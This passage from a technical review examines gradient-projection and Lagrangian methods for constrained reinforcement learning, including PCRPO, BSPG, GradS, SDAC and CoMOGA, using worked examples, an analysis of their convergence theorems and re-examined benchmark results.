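At a Pareto stationary point, either the reward and cost gradients are exactly opposed or one of them is zero. There are usually infinitely many such points, each with a different trade-off between reward and cost. *Pareto Navigation Gradient Descent* (2021) notes that MGDA's fixed points are exactly the Pareto stationary points, and that which one it reaches depends on the starting point in a way that is hard to control. Liu and colleagues make the same criticism of PCGrad.

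The first-order conditions for a constrained optimum, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, are stricter. For some multiplier $\lambda$ they require

$$g_r+\lambda g_s=0,\qquad \lambda\ge0,\qquad J_C\le d,\qquad \lambda\,(J_C-d)=0.$$

A Pareto stationary point with positive weight on reward satisfies the first two conditions. The other two involve the cost limit, so a rule that uses only gradients cannot enforce them. Under the last condition, a policy can stop below the limit only if $\lambda=0$, which means the reward gradient is zero.

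### An example that stops in the wrong place

Suppose a policy has two parameters, $x$ and $y$, with

$$J_R=-(x-2)^2-(y-1)^2,\qquad J_C=x,\qquad d=1.$$

Reward is highest at $(2,1)$, which exceeds the cost limit. The best permitted point is $(1,1)$, with a reward of −1 and a Lagrange multiplier of 2. The reward and safety gradients are $g_r=(2(2-x),\,2(1-y))$ and $g_s=(-1,0)$. They point in opposite directions wherever $y=1$ and $x<2$, so every such point is Pareto stationary.

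Write $a=2-x$ and $b=1-y$. With equal weights, symmetric projection moves $(x,y)$ along

$$\left(-\frac{b^2}{2(a^2+b^2)},\ \ b+\frac{ab}{2(a^2+b^2)}\right).$$

The cost falls as long as $b$ is not zero, but the fall slows rapidly as $y$ approaches 1. For very small steps, the quantity $(a^2+b^2)e^{4a}$ stays constant along the path. Starting from $(1.5,0)$, where this quantity equals $1.25e^2$, the path meets the line $y=1$ at $a\approx0.72$. The policy therefore stops at a cost of 1.28, over the limit, even though every step lowered the cost and raised the reward.

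The same calculation for other rules gives different stopping points. The table also includes a start at $(0.5,0)$, which is under the limit.

| Rule | Final cost from (1.5, 0) | Final reward | Final cost from (0.5, 0) | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward projected | 1.50 | −0.25 | 0.50 | −2.25 |
| Symmetric projection | 1.28 | −0.52 | 0.43 | −2.46 |
| Normalised sum | 1.19 | −0.65 | 0.35 | −2.73 |
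| MGDA | 1.09 | −0.84 | 0.26 | −3.01 |
| Constrained optimum | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

From the unsafe start, every rule ends over the limit. From the safe start, every rule stops with at least half of the allowance unused, and its reward falls short of the best value, zero, by more than twice as much as it has to. CAGrad with $c<1$ converges to the maximum of reward minus cost regardless of where it starts, but here that maximum is at $(1.5,1)$, which is also over the limit.

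Real training has noisy gradients, which are rarely exactly opposed, so the policy would not stop dead. It would drift along the line of stationary points instead. If the noise in the two estimates is independent, with noise levels $n_r$ and $n_s$ relative to the true gradients, symmetric projection raises cost on average when

$$\|g_r\|\,\frac{n_s^2}{1+n_s^2}>\|g_s\|\,\frac{n_r^2}{1+n_r^2}$$

and lowers it when the inequality is reversed. With equal noise levels, the longer gradient wins. In the example, the lengths match at $x=1.5$, so the policy drifts towards a cost of 1.5 from either start. Noise can thus free a policy from a bad stopping point, but the place it drifts to is still unrelated to the limit.

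### What the slack band corrects

PCRPO's slack band makes the updates depend on the cost limit again. If the band is fixed from 0.8 to 1.2, around the limit of 1, then from $(1.5,0)$ PCRPO takes pure safety steps until the cost reaches 1.2. It then blends the two gradients and stops at a cost of about 1.05. From $(0.5,0)$, it takes reward steps until the cost reaches 0.8. Blending then pushes the cost back below the band, reward steps raise it again, and the policy ends up at $(0.8,1)$ with a reward of −1.44.

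Both results are much better than blending alone, but neither is the optimum. The band corrects a policy that leaves it, but not one that stalls inside. In the ESPO paper, Gu and colleagues define the safe region as every policy that exceeds the limit by at most $h^+$, so a final cost of 1.05 counts as safe even though it violates the original constraint. If both slacks shrink to zero and training continues long enough, the example ends at $(1,1)$, because the algorithm has become CRPO by then.

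### What PCRPO's theorems prove

Gu and colleagues state that their method guarantees steady improvement and convergence to "the optimal performance" for all angles below 180 degrees. The stalling example contradicts the convergence claim if "optimal" refers to the constrained problem. This discrepancy comes from the quantity used in the two theorems in the paper's appendix.

Theorem B.1 covers conflicting gradients. For a step size $\alpha\le1/L$, where $L$ bounds how fast the gradient of $f$ can change, it gives the lower bound

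$$f_{t+1}-f_t\ \ge\ \frac{\alpha\sin^2\phi}{8}\left(3\|g_r\|^2+3\|g_s\|^2+2\cos\phi\,\|g_r\|\|g_s\|\right).$$

Theorem B.2 covers angles below 90 degrees and gives the bound $\tfrac38\alpha\|g_r+g_s\|^2$. In both theorems, $f$ is reward minus cost, so it can rise even when reward falls or cost rises. The theorems apply only to blended updates, not to the reward-only and safety-only steps that PCRPO takes outside its band.

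Steady improvement doesn't imply convergence to a maximum either. The bound in Theorem B.1 contains $\sin^2\phi$, which approaches zero as the gradients become exactly opposed, so the guaranteed gains can shrink to zero at any Pareto stationary point. Neither theorem includes the cost limit. In the example, $f$ rises from −2.75 at the start to about −1.80 at the stall, close to its maximum of −1.75. At the constrained optimum $f$ is −2, so a policy would have to reduce $f$ to get there from the stall.

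*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* makes a similar criticism, that PCRPO "certifies only the summed objective", and proves a stronger result for its own algorithm, CCPO. CCPO multiplies each projected gradient by the length of the other original gradient and rescales the total, which gives a step in the same direction as the normalised sum. With exact gradients, one step of fixed size improves both objectives whenever they conflict, if the step size is below both $1/(2L_r)$ and $1/(2L_s)$, where $L_r$ and $L_s$ bound the curvature of reward and risk. This limit does not depend on the angle between the gradients or the ratio of their lengths.

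This settles the question of improvement per step, but not where training ends. In the example, CCPO's direction alone would stop at 1.19. The algorithm avoids such stalls by taking a pure safety step whenever the gradients are nearly opposed. If the risk gradient also stays large while the risk is above its minimum, the paper proves that CCPO reaches nearly the lowest possible risk, and then a point where reward can't improve without more risk. That is the right target when any violation is unacceptable. But if the user has set a cost limit of 25 and the lowest achievable cost is 2, minimizing risk leaves most of the allowance unused.

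### Why the best policy usually sits on the limit

In their first theorem, Fan and colleagues show where the optimum lies in problems with finitely many states and actions. If every policy with the highest unconstrained reward exceeds the cost limit $d$, then every best permitted policy has a cost of exactly $d$.

The proof works by mixing two policies. Suppose the cost limit is 25 and someone claims that the best permitted policy has reward 80 and cost 15. Suppose also that the best unconstrained policy has reward 100 and cost 65. If we pick one of the two at random at the start of each run, choosing the unconstrained one with probability 0.2, the expected cost is $0.8\times15+0.2\times65=25$, which is within the limit. The expected reward is 84, so the proposed policy was not the best. In a CMDP, some single policy always has the same expected reward and cost as such a mixture, so the argument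 doesn't depend on picking policies at random.

A neural network may be unable to represent that single policy. The theorem applies to a network only if the network can achieve the best permitted reward over all policies, and even then there may be local optima below the cost limit. A policy at the limit is also not necessarily optimal, since every point with $x=1$ in the example is at the limit.

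### Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient

BSPG, short for Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient, adds a push towards the limit to the projected reward gradient. Without the normalisation of $g_r$ that Fan and colleagues use in their implementation, the direction is

$$g_r^+ +\nu\,(J_C-d)\,\frac{g_s}{\|g_s\|}.$$

The first part is the tangential component and the second is the normal component. In the example, the tangential component changes only $y$ and the normal component changes only $x$. The update is $(-\nu(x-1),\,2(1-y))$, so $x$ and $y$ both approach 1 from any starting point, including both in the table. With the tangential component alone, the updates would have stopped at $(1.5,1)$ or $(0.5,1)$.

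Collecting the terms shows that BSPG is a Lagrangian method whose multiplier comes from a formula and not from a learning rule. Its direction equals $g_r+\lambda g_s$ with

$$\lambda=-\frac{g_r\cdot g_s}{\|g_s\|^2}+\frac{\nu\,(J_C-d)}{\|g_s\|}.$$

The first term is the weight that projection alone would give to the safety gradient. The second raises that weight when the cost is over the limit and lowers it when the cost is under. At $(1.5,0)$ with $\nu=1$, the multiplier is $1+0.5=1.5$, and at the optimum it is 2, the correct KKT value. It responds to the current cost immediately, without the delay of a learned multiplier, but any error in the current gradients or cost estimate passes directly into the update.

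Fan and colleagues prove three results about this update, all for exact gradients and an exactly known cost:

- The cost converges to $d$ from either side, if the gradients are bounded and change smoothly, the cost gradient's length never falls below a positive constant, and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate.
- The tangential component never lowers reward to first order, and raises it unless the two gradients are parallel.
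- If the parameters converge, they do so at a first-order stationary point for reward among policies with cost exactly $d$. This point satisfies the KKT conditions if it is also a local optimum of the original problem.

In a run of $T$ updates, the expected squared distance from the cost limit at a randomly drawn update shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt T$. This bound implies only a $T^{-1/4}$ rate for the typical distance, so guaranteeing a tenfold reduction takes 10,000 times as many updates. The second result covers only one part of the update, so a policy over the limit may well lose reward overall while the normal component lowers its cost. The third result assumes that the parameters converge but does not prove it.

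Fan and colleagues state that their theorems do not cover the practical algorithm, which uses normalised PPO gradients and an estimated cost. They also say that PCRPO was proved to converge to a KKT point, but PCRPO's own theorems prove less than that.

### When the limit doesn't matter

BSPG moves towards the limit even when the best policy's cost is below it. If the limit in the example is raised from 1 to 3, the unconstrained optimum $(2,1)$ is permitted, with reward 0 at a cost of 2. BSPG still drives the cost to 3 and finishes at $(3,1)$, where the reward is −1. The multiplier there is −2, so the update rewards cost. The convergence results still hold, because $(3,1)$ is the best point with a cost of exactly 3.

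There is a simple remedy, which is to keep the multiplier from going negative. Zhang, Raghunathan and colleagues (2025) analyse such a rule in *Constrained Optimization From a Control Perspective via Feedback Linearization*. With one constraint and ordinary distances, their multiplier is

$$\lambda=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{K(J_C-d)-g_r\cdot g_s}{\|g_s\|^2}\right),$$

where $K$ is a positive constant. When $K$ is one over the step size, the discrete version is the policy projection that PCPO uses, also with ordinary distances. Smaller values of $K$ correct the cost more gradually.

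Below the limit, this rule only caps how fast the cost may rise, at $K$ times the remaining allowance. It doesn't push the cost toward the limit, so the cost rises only when following the reward gradient raises it. With the limit at 3, the rule stops at $(2,1)$. With the limit at 1, it reaches $(1,1)$, as BSPG does. Zhang and colleagues prove convergence to the KKT conditions for exact gradients and continuously changing parameters, under assumptions that include a bounded multiplier. Their experiments are on logistic regression, so the behaviour with noisy policy gradients is untested.

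*CSPO* also treats the two sides of the limit differently, by adding a penalty proportional to the squared excess over the limit. The penalty and its gradient are zero at every permitted point, so the problem keeps the same KKT solutions. BSPG's upward push does not preserve these solutions, as the change of limit shows.

### Does the gradient angle carry the wrong information?

Fan and colleagues object to angle-based methods because two policies can have similar gradients and very different costs. The example supports this objection. On the line $y=1$, the angle is 180 degrees at costs of 0.43, 1 and 1.28, but the right response is to raise the cost at 0.43, stop at 1 and lower the cost at 1.28.

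The objection is weaker against PCRPO and ESPO as complete algorithms, since both compare the estimated cost with the limit before they use the angle. It still applies inside the band, where they treat a policy at the lower edge the same way as one at the upper edge.

The distance from the limit isn't enough to decide whether to raise the cost either, because whether unused allowance is worth anything depends on the gradients. Fan and colleagues show that using a small amount of it changes reward by about $-g_r\cdot g_s/\|g_s\|^2$ per unit of cost. At the point $(0.43,1)$ this rate is 3.14, and moving to the limit would raise reward from −2.46 to −1. If the gradients agree, the rate is negative, and raising the cost lowers reward. BSPG computes the inner product $g_r\cdot g_s$ for its projection but doesn't use it to decide whether to raise the cost. Zhang and colleagues' rule does, through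 the sign of the multiplier.

### Raising cost on a wrong estimate

BSPG settles where the estimated cost equals the limit. If the estimate is 5 too low and the limit is 25, the true cost settles at 30. CRPO has the same weakness because it keeps taking reward steps until the estimate exceeds the limit. Unlike CRPO, BSPG can also raise the cost by design when there is no reward to gain, but it approaches the limit more gradually because the normal component shrinks along the way.

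Cost estimates can err in the dangerous direction, by being too low. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, compared the cost critics' estimates with average costs over 1,000 episodes for CPO and PID Lagrangian (a multiplier method with extra terms to damp oscillation). The critics consistently underestimated the true cost across several tasks.

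Their explanation is that training selects actions for their low estimated cost, and so favours actions whose costs the critic underestimates. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 8 or 12. The lower of the two estimates is 8 three times out of four, so it averages 9. Gao and colleagues didn't test BSPG, where the error may be larger or smaller.

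BSPG's own estimate of the distance from the limit combines the critic with observed costs:

$$\hat\delta=\overline{V_C(s_0)}+\left(\bar c-\overline{V_C(s)}\right)-d.$$

Here $\overline{V_C(s_0)}$ is the critic's average prediction for the initial states, $\bar c$ is the mean discounted cost in the batch, and $\overline{V_C(s)}$ is the average prediction over all visited states. If the critic is too low by the same amount everywhere, the errors cancel. But the two averages cover different states, so the estimate can be wrong even when the critic is perfect, and Fan and colleagues present the formula as a heuristic with no guarantee. Suppose the expected cost from the start is 40, and the visited states have 20 still to come on average. If $\bar c$ is the average over whole episodes, a perfect critic gives an estimated cost of $40+40-20=60$. Overestimating the cost is the safer error, but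 with a limit of 60 it would leave a third of the limit unused.

It seems wise to measure the cost directly on fresh episodes from time to time, and to aim below the limit by a margin that reflects the error in the estimate. Even with a perfect estimate, a policy whose expected cost equals the limit will exceed it in about half of evaluation batches.

### The test against CRPO and ESPO

Fan and colleagues tested BSPG on one task, SafetyPointGoal1, in which a simulated robot navigates to goals under a safety constraint. BSPG earned more reward than CRPO and ESPO and kept its cost near the limit, while their costs settled well below it. The absolute distance between cost and limit was consistently smallest for BSPG.

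That last measure favours BSPG by design, since the normal component reduces it. It also gives the same score to a policy 5 over the cost limit and a policy 5 under it. The reward result is more informative, but the text gives neither the cost limit nor the number of training runs. Fan and colleagues also say that the test doesn't imply a general ranking.

CRPO's low cost is the most puzzling part of the result. Below the limit, CRPO follows the reward gradient alone, so its cost should rise to the limit whenever that earns more reward, as it did in the CRPO paper's experiments. Large safety steps, noisy cost estimates or unsuitable settings could each have kept the cost lower here. Running BSPG without the upward push would show how much of the extra reward comes from seeking the limit and how much from the projected reward gradient.

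## Handling several constraints at once

A self-driving car has to avoid collisions, stay in its lane and keep above a minimum speed, and each requirement has its own cost and cost limit. With several costs, the safety gradients can conflict with one another as well as with the reward gradient, and they can also duplicate one another. In Yao and colleagues' driving example, staying in the lane and avoiding collisions require nearly the same change in the policy, while staying in the lane conflicts with keeping above the minimum speed.

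The number of possible conflicts grows quickly as constraints are added. Ten constraints and one reward make 55 pairs of gradients. Methods either use only some of the constraints in each update or solve for a step that accounts for all of them.

### Conflicting, redundant and independent constraints

Yao and colleagues classify each pair of constraints by the cosine between their gradients. Let $g_i$ be the safety gradient of constraint $i$. For chosen thresholds $\sigma$, $\kappa$ and $\eta$, two constraints are

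- $\sigma$-conflicting if $\cos(g_i,g_j)\le-\sigma$,
- $\kappa$-redundant if $\cos(g_i,g_j)\ge\kappa$,
- $\eta$-independent if $-\eta\le\cos(g_i,g_j)\le\eta$.

The sign convention doesn't matter here, because reversing both gradients leaves the cosine unchanged. The labels apply only to the current policy, so two constraints can be redundant early in training and conflict later.

Redundant constraints cause trouble in Lagrangian methods because each constraint has its own multiplier. Suppose two identical costs are both 10 over their limits and the multipliers' learning rate is 0.01. Each multiplier rises by 0.1 per update, so the total weight on the duplicated cost rises by 0.2. Duplication does no harm at the optimum, where only the sum of the two multipliers matters. During training, however, it acts like a doubled learning rate, making the multipliers more likely to overshoot and the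 policy overcautious as a result.

Conflicting constraints pull the policy in opposite directions, which Yao and colleagues argue can trap it near its starting point. They acknowledge that conflict is not a problem in itself, and that averaging all the constraint gradients should in principle lead to the best policy. They argue for intervening because of what happens during training.

### How GradS chooses a gradient

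GradS (gradient shaping) is an addition to Lagrangian methods. It changes only the constraint part of the policy update. With $N$ constraints and multipliers $\lambda_i$, each update does the following:

1. Shuffle the constraints.
2. Put the first one in a set $\mathcal{G}$ of kept constraints.
3. Go through the others in order. Add each one to $\mathcal{G}$ if its cosine with every constraint already there lies strictly between $-\sigma$ and $\kappa$. Otherwise drop it for this update.
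4. Choose one constraint $i$ from $\mathcal{G}$ at random, with equal probabilities.
5. Multiply its weighted gradient $\lambda_i g_i$ by $|\mathcal{G}|/N$, the share of constraints kept, and add the result to the reward gradient.

GradS drops gradients instead of projecting them, so the chosen gradient keeps its direction even if it opposes a constraint that GradS dropped. GradS also does not compare any constraint's gradient with the reward gradient, so when reward and safety conflict, only the multipliers determine the balance between them.

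Consider a car with four constraints and these cosines between their safety gradients:

| | Collision | Lane | Minimum speed | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 1 | 0.96 | −0.80 | 0 |
| Lane | 0.96 | 1 | −0.77 | 0.28 |
| Minimum speed | −0.80 | −0.77 | 1 | 0 |
| Comfort | 0 | 0.28 | 0 | 1 |

Let $\sigma=0.5$ and $\kappa=0.9$, and suppose the shuffle gives the order lane, collision, minimum speed, comfort. GradS keeps lane because it comes first. It drops collision as redundant with lane (0.96) and minimum speed as conflicting with lane (−0.77). Comfort has a cosine of 0.28 with lane, so it stays. The kept set is lane and comfort, and the scaling factor is 2/4. If the random draw picks comfort, the update is

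$$g_r+\tfrac12\,\lambda_{\text{comfort}}\,g_{\text{comfort}}.$$

This update leaves out the collision gradient. In each shuffle, only the first of collision, lane and minimum speed is kept, while comfort is always kept. Averaged over many shuffles, the weights before the multipliers are therefore 1/12 for each of those three and 1/4 for comfort. GradS gives more weight to constraints that are unrelated to the others, regardless of how much they matter or how far they are over their limits. The multipliers can compensate, since a dropped constraint's multiplier keeps rising while its cost is over the limit, but this takes time.

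The filter also doesn't check whether a constraint's multiplier is zero. The lane constraint's multiplier may be zero when that constraint is well satisfied. If the lane constraint then comes first in the shuffle, it still removes the collision constraint from the update and adds nothing itself. An implementation could avoid this by dropping constraints with zero multipliers before the shuffle.

In practice, noise may leave GradS much more reliable at removing duplicate constraints than conflicting ones. Costs that nearly duplicate each other usually have strongly correlated errors when their gradients come from the same rollouts. If the noise is three times as long as the true gradients and the errors have a correlation of 0.9, a true cosine of 0.96 would measure about 0.91, and GradS would still drop one of the pair. Uncorrelated noise of the same size would shrink the cosine between even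 strongly conflicting gradients almost to zero, so GradS would keep both constraints. The same shrinkage occurs between reward and safety gradients.

### The convergence bound

Yao and colleagues prove a bound on the constraint gradient that GradS uses, written here as $\nabla V^{\mathcal G}$. They assume that some policy satisfies all the limits, that no constraint gradient is longer than $G_{\max}$, and that the curvature of each cost is at most $L$. With learning rate $\alpha$ and $T$ updates, the bound is

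$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla V^{\mathcal G}\|^2\ \le\ \frac{V_0-V^*}{T\alpha}+G_{\max}^2\big(\mathbb{E}[N_R]+\mathbb{E}[N_C]\big)+\frac{\alpha G_{\max}^2L}{2}.$$

Here $V_0-V^*$ is how far the cost starts above its minimum, and $N_R$ and $N_C$ are the numbers of redundant and conflicting constraints that GradS drops in an update.

Longer training shrinks the term for the starting point, and a smaller learning rate shrinks the term with $\alpha L$, but neither shrinks the term for dropped constraints. Dropping a constraint leaves a gap of up to $G_{\max}$ in every update where it happens, and unlike random noise, this gap doesn't average out over many updates. The term vanishes only if GradS stops dropping constraints, either because the gradients become less similar and less opposed or because the user loosens the thresholds.

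This makes the guarantee weak. In the car example, GradS always drops two constraints, so the right-hand side is at least $2G_{\max}^2$. But with multipliers of 1, the scaled gradient can't be longer than $G_{\max}/2$, so its squared length is at most $G_{\max}^2/4$ even without the theorem. The bound can be informative only if GradS drops less than one constraint per update on average.

The bound also applies to cost alone, although the cost gradients are usually not zero at a constrained optimum. Yao and colleagues present the leftover terms as an advantage, because a policy that doesn't settle at a zero gradient can escape a local optimum. That may happen, but an upper bound on the gradient's length can't prove that it does.

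### GradS in experiments

Yao and colleagues tested GradS on two simulated benchmarks. In Bullet-Safety-Gym, a ball, a car or a drone earns reward for following a circular path. In Safety-Gymnasium, a point robot or a car earns reward for reaching goals. The two-cost versions penalize high speed and either crossing a boundary or hitting an obstacle, and these two costs are likely to be redundant. The three-cost versions add a penalty for low speed, which is likely to conflict with the penalty for high speed.

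The GradS paper compares its method with three other ways of choosing constraint gradients. The first adds them all, the second uses only the gradient of the cost furthest over its limit, and the third picks a constraint at random. The paper calls the random version CRPO, but it is a Lagrangian adaptation. Unlike the original, it chooses among all the constraints, violated or not, and adds the chosen constraint's gradient to the reward gradient, so it can use an update on a satisfied constraint while another is over its limit.

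On Bullet-Safety-Gym, Yao and colleagues combined every rule with Lagrangian versions of PPO, TRPO, SAC and DDPG. SAC and DDPG are off-policy, meaning they reuse experience from earlier policies. Each result is an average over five seeds and 20 episodes. The table gives reward, then normalised cost, averaged over the four algorithms. Normalised cost is the largest ratio of any cost to its limit, so a value above 1 means at least one constraint is violated.

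| Task | GradS | All constraints | Random (adapted CRPO) | Most violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, two costs | 250 / 1.10 | 238 / 1.03 | 279 / 2.21 | 251 / 1.16 |
| Car, two costs | 217 / 1.11 | 142 / 2.05 | 221 / 1.76 | 157 / 1.01 |
| Drone, two costs | 367 / 0.92 | 230 / 0.84 | 425 / 2.21 | 242 / 0.84 |
| Ball, three costs | 293 / 0.77 | 164 / 1.68 | 696 / 2.92 | 99 / 1.81 |
| Car, three costs | 197 / 0.72 | 22 / 2.94 | 213 / 1.46 | 5 / 2.73 |
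| Drone, three costs | 551 / 1.01 | 312 / 1.75 | 633 / 3.06 | 314 / 1.70 |

These averages are recalculated from the individual results because some of the printed averages don't match them. The largest discrepancy is in the adapted CRPO's reward on the ball task with three costs, which is printed as 504.

The adapted CRPO earned more reward than GradS in 20 of the 24 combinations of task and algorithm, but it met the limits in only 3. GradS met them in 13 and came within 10 per cent of them in another 8. GradS's advantage over adding all the constraints is clearest with three costs, where it earned more reward at a lower normalised cost on every task. With two costs the results are more mixed, and on the ball task adding all the constraints earned almost the same reward at a slightly lower cost.

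On Safety-Gymnasium the only base algorithm was PPO with multipliers:

| Task | GradS | All constraints | Random (adapted CRPO) | Most violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, two costs | 16.7 / 0.84 | 1.5 / 1.03 | 18.3 / 1.75 | 6.8 / 1.39 |
| Car, two costs | 30.6 / 1.11 | 0.2 / 1.12 | 31.4 / 1.03 | 2.7 / 1.20 |
| Point, three costs | 18.1 / 1.04 | 7.3 / 0.85 | 19.1 / 1.68 | 1.4 / 1.19 |
| Car, three costs | 2.2 / 0.98 | −2.2 / 1.28 | 9.8 / 1.93 | −1.2 / 1.63 |

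The pattern is similar except on the car task with two costs, where the adapted CRPO had slightly more reward and slightly lower cost than GradS. Both differences are small compared with the variation in the results.

It is unclear why random selection led to such high costs. On average, it gives every constraint a weight of $1/N$. GradS gives a weight of $1/N$ to the constraints it keeps and nothing to the rest, so with the same multipliers it would push less hard against redundant costs. Yao and colleagues suggest that random selection neglects a constraint when constraints of another type greatly outnumber it. This can't explain the results on tasks with two costs, where each cost is chosen half the time. The multipliers may have evolved differently under the two rules. Testing the filter, the random choice and the scaling separately would help find the cause.

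In another experiment, Yao and colleagues added more constraints to the ball task, and GradS performed about equally well as the number grew. The new constraints were nearly duplicates of the existing ones, with similar speed thresholds and boundary positions. The filter handles near-duplicates best, so the result is little evidence of how it would perform with ten constraints that are all different.

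### Why three gradients are harder than two

Projection can keep information from every constraint, but PCGrad's guarantee of improving every objective holds only for two gradients. With three or more, PCGrad removes each gradient's conflicts with the others one at a time, in random order. Removing one conflict can bring back another, and the final update depends on the order.

Take a reward gradient and the safety gradients of two constraints:

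$$g_r=(1,0,0.3),\qquad g_1=(-1,2,0.3),\qquad g_2=(-1,-2,0.3).$$

All three pairs conflict. Projecting $g_r$ against $g_1$ gives $(0.82,0.36,0.35)$, which still conflicts with $g_2$. Projecting that result against $g_2$ gives $(0.54,-0.20,0.44)$, which conflicts with $g_1$ again. PCGrad stops there because it projects against each of the other gradients at most once.

PCGrad processes the two safety gradients the same way, then adds the three results. The table shows the first-order effect of the sum for two possible projection orders. In both, PCGrad projects $g_r$ against $g_1$ and then $g_2$, as above.

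| Order for each safety gradient | Change in reward | Change in cost 1 | Change in cost 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against reward, then the other constraint | −0.64 | −1.41 | −2.23 |
| Against the other constraint, then reward | +0.67 | −0.22 | −1.04 |

Both rows use the same gradients and rule, but one order improves all three objectives and the other lowers reward. A step along $(0,0,1)$ improves all three in either case, since it has a positive inner product with every gradient. MGDA finds this direction regardless of order, because the shortest weighted average of the three gradients is $(0,0,0.3)$.

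If the last component of each gradient is zero instead of 0.3, no common improving direction exists. The gradients then satisfy $2g_r+g_1+g_2=0$, so for any step $\Delta$,

$$2\,g_r\cdot\Delta+g_1\cdot\Delta+g_2\cdot\Delta=0,$$

and the three inner products can't all be positive. No two of these gradients are exactly opposed, and any two of them share an improving direction. Checking pairs therefore cannot reveal whether all the objectives can improve together.

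A policy network has thousands of parameters, so a few gradients will rarely cancel this exactly. More often, some direction improves all the objectives, but very slowly. If the last component were 0.03, the best worst-case improvement per unit of step length would also be 0.03, which noise could easily hide.

When the objectives have a natural ranking, the order of projection can follow it. *LPPG-RL*, by Qiu, Wang and colleagues, projects policy gradients for subtasks with explicit priorities. The order is then no longer arbitrary, but someone must decide, for instance, whether staying in the lane always matters more than keeping a minimum speed.

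### Reducing all the violated costs together

Another way to avoid dependence on order is to write a requirement for each constraint and solve for one step that meets them all. Kim, Lee and Oh (2023), in *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, call their version gradient integration. It is the recovery step of their algorithm, SDAC, and it ignores reward. SDAC uses it only when no policy within the trust region appears to satisfy every constraint.

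With $g_k$ as the safety gradient of constraint $k$ and $F$ as the Fisher matrix, the step $\Delta$ solves

$$\min_\Delta\ \tfrac12\Delta^{\top}F\Delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_k\cdot\Delta\ge c_k\ \text{ for every } k,$$

$$c_k=\min\!\Big(\sqrt{2\delta\,g_k^{\top}F^{-1}g_k},\ \ J_k-d_k+\zeta\Big).$$

$c_k$ is the required reduction in cost $k$, normally the excess over the limit plus a small safety margin $\zeta$. The square root caps it at the largest reduction that any step in the trust region could achieve for that cost alone. Without the cap, a cost with a long gradient or a large violation could dominate the step. If a cost is comfortably under its limit, $c_k$ is negative, so that cost may rise a little. If the solution is longer than the trust region allows, SDAC shortens it without changing its direction.

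As an example, take the two safety gradients without their last component, $g_1=(-1,2)$ and $g_2=(-1,-2)$. Let $F$ be the identity and let the longest permitted step be 0.5. Suppose cost 1 has to fall by 3 and cost 2 by 0.2. The cap lowers the requirement for cost 1 to 1.12. The shortest step that meets both requirements is $(-0.66,0.23)$, which has length 0.70, so SDAC shortens it to $(-0.47,0.16)$. Cost 1 then falls by 0.80 and cost 2 by 0.14. A full step for cost 1 alone would lower it by 1.12 but raise cost 2 by 0.67, leaving a larger violation of the constraint on cost 2 for a later update to repair.

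Kim and colleagues prove that gradient integration satisfies every constraint after a finite number of updates if the trust region is small enough. Most importantly, the proof assumes that each constraint function is convex in the policy's parameters. Convexity guarantees that a step meeting all the requirements exists whenever some policy satisfies the limits with margin to spare. The cost of a neural network policy is generally not convex, so two violated costs can have exactly opposed gradients, and no step can then meet both requirements, even though a safe policy exists elsewhere.

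The experiments used two four-legged robots and one two-legged robot, each with constraints on balance, body height and the timing of foot contacts. On average, SDAC needed 1.93 times fewer steps than the next best method to satisfy all three constraints. SDAC also has a different kind of critic, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of gradient integration. In a separate test that changed only the recovery step, gradient integration reached the limits faster and with steadier training curves than a rule that reduced the violated costs one at a time, always starting with balance. This is good evidence for treating the constraints together, although a rule that picked the most violated cost might have done better than one with a fixed order.

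Kim and colleagues say that computation grows with the square of the number of constraints. This was manageable with three constraints, and SDAC's training time ranked third of four algorithms on one of the four-legged robots. Yao and colleagues object that the method is tied to TRPO-style updates, whereas GradS works with any Lagrangian method.

### Several rewards as well as several costs

A walking robot may have to match a commanded speed and save energy while staying balanced. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, extend the same approach to such problems. Their algorithm, CoMOGA, turns every reward into a constraint that demands a minimum improvement. While the policy is within all its cost limits, the step solves

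$$\min_\Delta\ \Delta^{\top}F\Delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_{r,i}\cdot\Delta\ge\omega_i e_i,\qquad J_k-g_k\cdot\Delta\le d_k,$$

for every reward $i$ and every constraint $k$. Here $e_i$ is the largest gain in reward $i$ that the trust region permits, and $\omega_i$, between 0 and 1, is the user's preference for that reward. CoMOGA then shortens the step if necessary. If any cost is over its limit, the algorithm drops the reward requirements and solves for the costs alone.

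CoMOGA doesn't depend on the units of reward, because multiplying one reward by ten multiplies both $g_{r,i}$ and $e_i$ by ten and leaves the requirement unchanged. With one reward and one conflicting cost exactly at its limit, the step points along the reward gradient after projection against the safety gradient. CoMOGA therefore includes one-sided projection as a special case, but it uses the correct metric and accounts for the limits.

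In the example where $2g_r+g_1+g_2=0$, MGDA would stop whatever the costs were, but whether CoMOGA stops depends on the cost limits. If both costs are at their limits, CoMOGA also stops, and stopping is correct because the point satisfies the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. If cost 2 is well under its limit, CoMOGA can let that cost rise and keep gaining reward.

Kim and colleagues prove that a slightly modified version of the algorithm converges, when the sets of states and actions are finite, to a policy that no other permitted policy beats on every reward. While the policy is safe, the modification caps the weight on each cost gradient at a constant times the trust region's size, which shrinks towards zero during training. In the limit, the modified algorithm follows the reward gradients when the policy is safe and the cost gradients when it isn't. PCRPO turns into a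 similar form of switching when its slack band shrinks.

In the experiments, one network learned policies for many different preferences. The main measure was hypervolume, roughly the range of reward combinations that the trained policies can match or exceed. CoMOGA had the highest hypervolume on every constrained task and met all the limits. These tasks included legged robots with three constraints and navigation with one or two. CoMOGA also had the highest hypervolume on three of six tasks without constraints.

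Kim and colleagues also added Lagrange multipliers to CAGrad, a conflict-averse rule, but the combination did not do as well as CoMOGA. On the four-legged robot, it broke the limit on body height. On the two-legged robot, it met all three limits but had a much lower hypervolume than CoMOGA. The comparison doesn't show whether the multipliers or CAGrad caused the difference.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that never letting any reward fall may confine the trained policies to a narrow part of the possible trade-offs. For example, training may have to give up some energy efficiency to reach a policy that strongly favours speed.

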